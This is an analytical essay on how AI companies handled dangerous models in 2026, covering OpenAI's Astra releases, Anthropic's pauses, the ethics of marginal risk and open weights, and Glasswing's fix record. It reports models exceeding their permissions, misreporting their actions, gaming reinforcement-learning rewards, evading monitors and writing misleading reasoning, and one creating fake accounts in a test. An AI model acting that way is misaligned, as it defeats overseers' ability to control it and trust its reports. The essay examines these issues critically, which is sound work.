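On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level and that it would soon release the model anyway. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports a compromise in which most of the model would be widely available, but only trusted testers would at first get its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

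The compromise addressed misuse but did much less about the model's own behaviour. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning and actions to catch misbehaviour, so a model that can evade a monitor is harder to supervise, whoever the customer is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) spends nearly 30 pages on how well people can monitor the model, including tests of whether it can evade a monitor on purpose. OpenAI evidently considered the results acceptable.

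### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

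Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Failing at both is worse than failing at either, because a user whose assistant exceeds its permissions will probably find out from the assistant's own report, if at all.

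Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The two are closely related, because a model that keeps trying when it is blocked will finish more tasks but may also try to get around rules.

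Beaumont writes that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Management has the final say at OpenAI, so managers seem to have listened to their staff. The announcement came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of growing pressure on the industry. The timing gave OpenAI another reason to want to look responsible, but it doesn't show that the company acted for appearances.

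OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had just disclosed cases in which its AI agents exceeded their instructions, such as by getting into government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Unlike a cancelled release, a training pause stops the next model from becoming more capable while the safety work catches up. Neither measure stops staff from using existing models.

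The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes academics who mostly welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted someone other than OpenAI to oversee such decisions. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that these decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for government regulation and complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes.

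Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a little too easy, because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market and presumably exceeded its permissions sometimes too, as every current model probably does. The relevant facts are how often a model does this and with what consequences, and Baronchelli acknowledged that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

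News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the new model came with stricter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI warned might interfere with some legitimate security research. Guarding against misuse by customers makes sense given GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, but these safeguards don't address the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

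On those faults, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which apparently means misleading the user about an obstacle to the task. Better scores on such tests would be some evidence of improvement, but Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove it. He wanted evidence that an improvement also holds in situations the tests don't cover. Outsiders would need to see such evidence before concluding that OpenAI had fixed the behaviour in seven weeks.

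### What employees told Axios

A week after the GPT-6.2 launch, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely (Mills, 2026). The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relies on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

Her sources said that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, for two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and gets a reward when its answer passes a test. As models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Second, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading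 version of it for the people monitoring them.

Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal and sell products built with them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

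The report is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, since two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. It's weaker evidence of how common the fear is, because both companies have thousands of employees and the worried ones are more likely to talk to a reporter. Outsiders can't test the technical claims because they don't have the models, but some of the claims fit what the companies had already disclosed. OpenAI had just cancelled a model for exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions, and had released another that was better at avoiding monitoring.

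Neither reply denied that some internal models were unsafe to release. Anthropic's answer also shows a weakness in keeping powerful models inside the company. If a model deceives the people supervising it, its developer's own computers are among the first things at risk.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing down AI development. He described a pause in releases, a delay in training, and a limit on Anthropic's own use of a model. News outlets reported different parts of this plan. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the pause in releases, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the delay in training.

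Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

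The pause in releases concerns models that Anthropic had already trained. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson presents the six weeks as the length of this pause, but they apply to training. In the passage on releases, Amodei makes resuming them conditional on better classifiers and gives no date. Since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public only three weeks earlier, the pause presumably began after that or covers only stronger models.

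Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. Of the three steps, this one most directly addresses the fear that a model could do harm without being released to customers.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will try waiting 14 days before using it in research on more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the essay Lotz covers, Amodei proposed that the whole industry wait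 perhaps 60 to 90 days.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the pause was a real sacrifice. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and might be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to the staff transfers as a separate sacrifice.

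The transfers are the more convincing evidence, because they take people away from building models for longer than six weeks. How much the delay itself set Anthropic back depends on what its computers would otherwise have been doing in November and December. Anthropic has given three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, the same kind of access as an employee, so they might be able to find out.

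Critics also objected to the strategy behind the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company near the front of the race can push its rivals towards better practices, and that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that Anthropic's example also encourages its rivals to race, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, since in one year Anthropic withheld one model from the public, sold a more capable one nine weeks later, and then paused again.

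### Did the type of danger decide the response?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it feared misuse, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model itself misbehaved. Treating the two dangers differently makes some sense, since vetting customers does little to stop a model from misbehaving. The other cases fit this pattern less well.

| Model | Main worry | What the company did | Time until a public release |
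|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Misuse for hacking | Gave it only to vetted partners | Nine weeks, when Fable 5 came out |
| GPT-6 Astra | Misuse for hacking, and signs of misalignment | Delayed it, then limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers | At least 24 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its permissions and misreporting its actions | Cancelled it | Seven weeks, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out |
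| New Anthropic models, November | Filters not good enough to prevent misuse | Paused their general release | No date given |

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest exception to a rule that misbehaviour leads to cancellation. OpenAI saw signs of misalignment and found that the model was better at avoiding monitoring, but released it anyway with limits on hacking. Mythos 5 is a weaker exception. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 after Mythos 5 had created fake accounts in the AI Security Institute's July test, but this behaviour came to light when customers already had Mythos 5, and in a test with its cyber safeguards off. The rule would still have to apply to it.

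The November pause shows that concern about misuse can lead a company to do more than restrict a model. Anthropic had released earlier models to the public with filters, but this time it judged that the filters weren't ready. It may still have given the new models to vetted partners, since Amodei referred only to general release.

That leaves one cancellation, which is too few to establish a pattern and has another plausible explanation. OpenAI was already selling a model that was less than four weeks old and did better on both failed tests. Customers still had a good product after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have meant giving up the first model of a new generation. On this view, companies cancel a model when they have a reasonable substitute and otherwise add restrictions. Even so, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be much better at working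 alone, an ability customers pay for.

The companies also resumed public releases quickly. Each of the three holds that have ended lasted nine weeks or less, while OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2, a far weaker model. The holds may have been short because the engineers worked fast. But in each case the company found a safeguard or a newer model that it considered good enough, so these holds don't show what a company would do if it couldn't find one. Many of the people who spoke to Axios believe their employers are already in that position.

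## When is it wrong to release a dangerous model?

It is clearly wrong for a company to release a model that is likely to cause a catastrophe. The difficult cases are models that will probably do a lot of good but have a small chance of doing great harm, mostly to people who never used them. People may disagree about how much danger releasing such a model adds, whether it matters that a rival will soon offer something similar, what the company owes to people who never agreed to the risk, or how responsible it is for what its users do.

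### Weighing harm against benefit

On the simplest view, a company may release a model if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, where expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends that companies base their thresholds for misuse on expected harm and separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it.

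Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for assessing it for open-weight models. The analyst describes the threat (who would misuse the model, and how), the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and lists the assumptions behind the answer.

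Marginal risk can differ a lot from one harm to another. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images, because people had already adapted open image generators to depict particular victims, and many of these generators could run on a phone or laptop. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. But they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Claude Mythos Preview has since proved far better than its predecessor at writing exploits, so that assumption should be checked again before anyone relies on it.

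Suppose there is a 1.0 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage, and a company's release of a new model would raise that chance to 1.4 percent. If nobody else could match the model, the release would add $200 million in expected damage each year. But if a rival will release an equally capable model in six months whatever the company does, the company's release only brings the extra danger forward by half a year. It then adds 0.2 percentage points in total, or $100 million in expected damage.

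On this view, the company may release the model if the benefits to society are worth more than $100 million. But it has to count benefits the same way it counts harm. If the rival's customers would get the same help in six months, the company can count only six months of benefits. Comparing several years of benefits with six months of harm would bias its decision toward release.

The choice of baseline matters too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several in use, including the technology of 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Suppose that in the example the yearly chance of an attack was 0.5 percent before modern AI. The new model adds 0.4 points to today's risk, but brings the total added by AI to 0.9 points. Both figures are correct, but a company that publishes only the smaller one hides how far the danger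 has grown. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

Some critics reject the whole approach because nobody knows the numbers. An attack with a yearly chance of 1 percent happens about once a century, so no one could learn from experience that a release had raised the chance to 1.4 percent. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for dangerous and highly uncertain technologies, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. Defenders can reply that a company that releases a model without estimating the harm is still assuming the harm is small, and that a written estimate at least gives others something to dispute.

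That reply is right, but it supports only a limited use of the numbers. If the harm exceeds the benefit even under optimistic assumptions, the company should not release the model. A result that favours release is much weaker evidence, because it may depend on a guess. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their test isn't a complete guide to release decisions, since it doesn't weigh benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

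### If others will release it anyway

The rival in the example halved the company's share of the damage. Many developers reason similarly. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

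The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the general argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" in an essay on the claim that it makes no difference what one person does. He remarks that most people would not take the argument very seriously in some cases, but that anyone who judges acts only by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

Five firms that all reason this way can do a lot of damage even if each one calculates correctly. Suppose each can build the model from the example, and their versions are ready six months apart. Once the first firm releases its model, attackers have all the help they need, so the later releases don't help them any further.

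| Firm | Month of release | Expected damage the firm adds, given what the others do | Total added damage by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $100 million | $0 |
| B | 6 | $0 | $100 million |
| C | 12 | $0 | $200 million |
| D | 18 | $0 | $300 million |
| E | 24 | $0 | $400 million |

After two years the public has faced $400 million in expected damage, but the five firms together admit to only $100 million. If all five had withheld their models, there would have been no added damage.

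In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one person's bowl of a hundred beans, and so plainly harms someone. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but everyone goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the harm.

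This covers developers who each add a little risk, but it doesn't fully cover firms B to E, whose releases add none. Derek Parfit addressed that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did, yet together they killed someone. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act by itself harms no one.

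Courts in some jurisdictions take a similar view. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but these courts would still hold every owner liable.

The best objection to Parfit is that firm C can't use his principle to decide what to do. If the other four are certain to release, holding back protects no one and deprives C's customers of a useful product. One answer is that C can rarely be certain the others will release. Kagan (2011) argues that an act that will probably change nothing can still be wrong if it has some chance of triggering a large harm. Suppose the firms decide at the same time and C gives each of the others an even chance of holding back. The chance that all four hold back is then one in 16, so C's release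 has an expected cost of $12.5 million a year, a sixteenth of $200 million. That is enough to matter, but it shrinks quickly as C becomes more confident that another firm will release.

A better answer is that the firms watch one another. Glover points out that an act which seems to make no difference may start a spiral by influencing what others do. If holding back would persuade B to wait another six months, A's release costs $200 million instead of $100 million. Whether A's restraint would have that effect depends on how the firms compete.

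The claim that a release adds nothing also depends on facts that a company may not know. Williams and colleagues point out that the claim holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Other harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users even if every company's model is equally unsafe.

The argument is weakest when the model itself may misbehave. A deceptive model is still dangerous when a rival has released another, so the risks largely add up. If each of the five models added 0.4 percentage points of risk, the yearly chance of an incident would reach 3.0 percent, and the added damage would be $1 billion a year.

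*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers to a laboratory that has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding that another laboratory is equally careless would not excuse the first. The comparison is a good answer to the excuse that everyone is doing it, but not a good argument against measuring marginal risk, because the first laboratory still adds its own 1 percent monthly risk.

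One reader of the post offered a harder case. Three developers are each 80 percent likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of doing so. The total risk is about 89 percent, but the third developer adds less than three percentage points. The post's author conceded that the original calculation was too simple for dangers of this size.

The argument that rivals offer similar models has some force, but it is limited. It is strongest when the rival's model is already available, attackers can get it just as easily, and misuse is the main danger. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro may meet these conditions for hosted models of similar hacking ability. The argument is weak when a company only predicts that someone will release a similar model.

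Even when it works, a company in C's position still belongs to a group that is causing harm together, and should try to get the group to stop. Anthropic recognised this in its May 2025 policy, promising that if it lowered its safeguards because of another developer, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to reduce that risk.

### Risk to people who never agreed to it

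The $100 million figure doesn't show who would be harmed. A patient whose operation is cancelled after an attack on a hospital's computers may never have used the model, and nobody asked the patient's permission before releasing it.

People can't have an absolute right to avoid every risk that others create, because nobody could then drive a car or heat a house. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a right that others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most people also gain from having roads. A large total benefit is not enough, since it might all go to other people.

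Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview only partly passes this test. The partners could fix their own systems, which benefits everyone who uses Apple or Microsoft products. A small hospital that runs old, specialised software would also be at risk if attackers got a similar model, but it may not receive any fixes. Anthropic's donations to open-source security groups help spread the benefit, though they were much smaller than the credits it pledged for using the model.

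Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether one could justify an act to each affected person separately. They don't allow many small gains to outweigh one person's grave loss. They think a doctor who can either save a life or cure any number of mild headaches must save the life. Applied strictly to risk, this rule could forbid many ordinary activities, because activities that involve millions of people will almost certainly kill someone.

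Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, avoids that result by comparing people's prospects before anyone knows who will come to harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.
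- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children healthy but cannot save 1,000 others, whose names are known in advance.

Frick chooses Vaccine 2, although about 1,000 children will probably die. Suppose death counts as 0, life with a paralysed leg as 8, and full health as 10. A parent who cared about only one child would pick Vaccine 2, with an expected value of 9.99, over Vaccine 1, with a value of 8. Every other parent would do the same, so one could tell each child that the choice was in that child's interest. Nobody could say this to the 1,000 named children under Vaccine 3, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

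A developer could argue similarly. Suppose the $50 billion of damage would fall equally on 100 million people, at $500 each. The release adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, so it costs each of them an expected $1. If each of them gets more than $1 of benefit from the model, the release is in each person's interest, although none of them agreed to it.

Rüger objects that this way of reasoning makes too much depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One box has thin glass, and the person inside will die if the villain shoots at it. The other 25 have thick glass, so the people inside would survive but be disfigured. You must choose whether he shoots at the one box or at the other 25. A contractualist would spare the person who would die.

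Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so any of the 26 hostages could be behind the thin glass. Frick's method then favours the single death, because each hostage has only a one in 26 chance of dying and would otherwise almost certainly be disfigured. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change the right answer.

His objection matters for AI companies because if a release is easier to justify when nobody knows who will suffer, a company has a reason not to find out. Frick can reply that ignorance excuses a decision only when learning more would take too much effort. Companies can often learn more with little effort. They could find out which hospitals, utilities and volunteer-run software projects are slow to repair flaws, and these would be more like the 1,000 named children than like the average member of the public.

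Even when releasing a model is a good bet, the people it harms have a complaint. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that views like Frick's cannot explain why society owes compensation to people harmed by a useful but risky practice. A release is easier to justify to its victims if someone will pay for their losses. A company that had to insure the public against the extra risk in the example would pay at least $100 million, and would soon learn whether its customers thought the model was worth that much.

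### Responsibility for what users do

If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal is responsible. People generally accept this defence from a kitchen knife maker, but less readily from a company that sells explosives to strangers, because that company can foresee a terrible misuse and could easily take precautions.

AI developers can hardly call misuse unforeseeable when they test for it and publish the results. Williams and colleagues add that this defence would be especially difficult for a company that had recognised a risk and then weakened its safeguards because a competitor had weaker ones.

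A court or a critic can count a developer's failure to test its models as careless in itself, so a developer that tests and records the dangers it finds is not necessarily worse off than one that never tests. Ziosi and colleagues note that good risk management requires an organisation to consider foreseeable misuses of its product as well as the intended uses.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a filter would cost the company in the example $20 million and halve the $100 million of added damage. The company would be careless by Hand's test if it didn't install the filter, because the filter would save others $50 million.

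Safety engineers also set an upper limit. In Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the general principle is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer that has taken every practicable precaution may therefore still have to hold a model back if the remaining risk is too high.

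Biologists have faced a similar problem with dual-use research, which can help prevent or cause disease. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. The dispute was about the value of the research and the danger of the details, and few people would have thought it enough to say that any attack would be the attacker's fault.

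Some biologists also use the argument from marginal risk. According to Williams and colleagues, people sometimes consider it fairly safe for another laboratory to study a virus that several already have, but not to create a new virus. But biologists do this work under strict outside regulation, so the laboratory doesn't make the final judgment about how much risk it adds.

By this comparison, the developer of a hosted model is more responsible for misuse than someone who publishes a paper. A paper's reader still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a model can do part of an attacker's work. The developer can also see what its users ask for and cut them off, which a journal cannot do with its readers. A developer that doesn't use these powers has less of an excuse when its model is misused.

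A developer can shift almost none of the blame to a user when a model causes harm that nobody asked for. When Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts in the AI Security Institute's test, no criminal user was involved, though the institute's test design contributed. An ordinary customer who gives a model an innocent task does even less to cause the harm than the institute did.

### Open weights

A company cannot take back published weights. This would matter less if it knew the risks, but usually the probabilities themselves are in doubt, a situation philosophers call uncertainty. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson argues that anyone not fully convinced by the experts' figures faces uncertainty, because experts have been wrong before.

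Suppose the 0.4 percentage points in the example is an average of two possibilities: a 90 percent chance that the model adds no risk and a 10 percent chance that it adds four points a year. A company that runs the model on its own servers finds out after three months which is true and shuts the model down if it is dangerous. Its rivals learn the same thing and hold back. The expected damage is a tenth of a point, or $50 million. If the company has published the weights, the danger may last for three years, until defenders catch up. The expected damage is then 1.2 points, or $600 million. The two releases looked equally risky on the first day, but the expected damage from publishing the weights is 12 times as large because nobody can withdraw them once the danger is known.

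Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of a catastrophe from open-weight models was not evidence of safety, since the models were improving quickly. They are right that the lack of harm from weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. But it is some evidence that the weak ones are, and a developer who wants to release a similarly capable model can reasonably cite it.

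The benefits of open weights are just as hard to take back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data elsewhere, speakers of neglected languages can adapt one to their needs, and security teams can use one without depending on a few large companies. Open weights may therefore meet Hansson's condition better than a restricted release that mostly helps large firms. But the people who suffer from a model's misuse may not be the ones who benefit from it, and nobody can withdraw the model if the arrangement turns out to be unfair.

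A developer that publishes a model's weights is also less able to justify the release by saying that others would have done the same. Rivals may offer equally capable hosted models, but they can still withdraw them. The first company to publish weights at a new level of ability makes that ability permanently available, whatever more cautious developers decide. Later releases add less risk, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over many releases that each looked acceptable.

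Developers of open models have to exercise reasonable care almost entirely before publication. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge an open model by what a well-funded team could make it do after retraining, and set lower capability thresholds for it than for a hosted one. Less skilled users also add to the risk, because one expert team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for tests of what open models can do after malicious fine-tuning.

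The available safeguards are not very durable. Tse and colleagues report that retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated advanced methods of making it forget dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer a model as a hosted or restricted service, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has appeared after a sufficient time. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese company Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in similar stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last.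 Z.AI co-wrote this account of its own conduct.

A delay of this kind gives defenders time to prepare and may reveal how ordinary users misuse the model. It reveals much less about what people will do once they have removed the safeguards, so a few months without incident on the company's own servers cannot replace tests of the model with its safeguards removed.

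## What are the costs of holding a model back?

When a company withholds a model, people who would have used it well have to do without it, and the company decides who gets help first. The main benefit is that defenders gain time. If they repair their systems before attackers get an equally capable model, that model will do less damage.

### How long does a head start last?

A head start ends when attackers can use a similar model without safeguards, usually an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on its cybersecurity measure as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

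AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a slightly shorter lag in July, of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it used fewer simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

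AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Open models seem to have matched it in about the time AISI had estimated. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, came out in November, five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview.

So Anthropic's restriction in April probably gave defenders seven months at most. They may have had less, because AISI saw a similar jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month. But withholding a model can also lengthen the head start, because rivals can't train their own models on its answers.

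Repairing software can also help attackers, because once an open-source project publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. It turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Defenders therefore need time to deliver a fix to users as well as write it.

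### Did defenders use the time?

Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. Seven months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results "a staggering failure". Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm, had reviewed the public ledger of flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the code, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Since Garrity's previous review in September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

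Garrity compares the 217 fixes with a total of 37,966 findings, which makes the project look worse than it is, because that total includes every suspected flaw the models reported, before anyone checked it. Anthropic (2026) publishes further counts on a dashboard and defines them in *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Count on 2 November | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every crash or suspected flaw, unchecked |
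| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Those the firms judged real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 that the firms had checked and 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, some of which may be false |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 217 | The number VulnCheck uses |

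It is not clear why the last two numbers differ so much. By the larger number, maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, and by the smaller, about 4 percent. Both rates are low, but Anthropic added nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries after early September, so maintainers may have had only a few weeks to fix those. By the ledger's count, though, they had made little progress on the older entries either.

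Anthropic was a bottleneck as well as the maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them through that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, though Anthropic admits that it hasn't yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Until it reports them, those flaws remain as dangerous as they were before the model found them.

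Anthropic has tried to speed things up by letting maintainers do more of the checking. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scanner that sends unreviewed reports straight to projects that ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and not yet assessed nine. His confirmation rate is far below the outside firms' 94.2 percent, though they reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Curl is also only one project, and new flaws are probably harder to find in it than in most.

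Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. The low number is weak evidence of exaggeration, because one would expect the same result if defenders had found and fixed the flaws first.

The ledger also leaves out much of the project. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that it covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Anthropic reported in an early update that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. If those accounts are right, large companies used the head start much better than volunteers did.

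Both critics have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, as Cornelißen mentions, and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that checks every flaw before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of the service's 120 reports. It's much easier to check 120 reports than 38,000, but the result suggests that maintainers act on reports they can trust.

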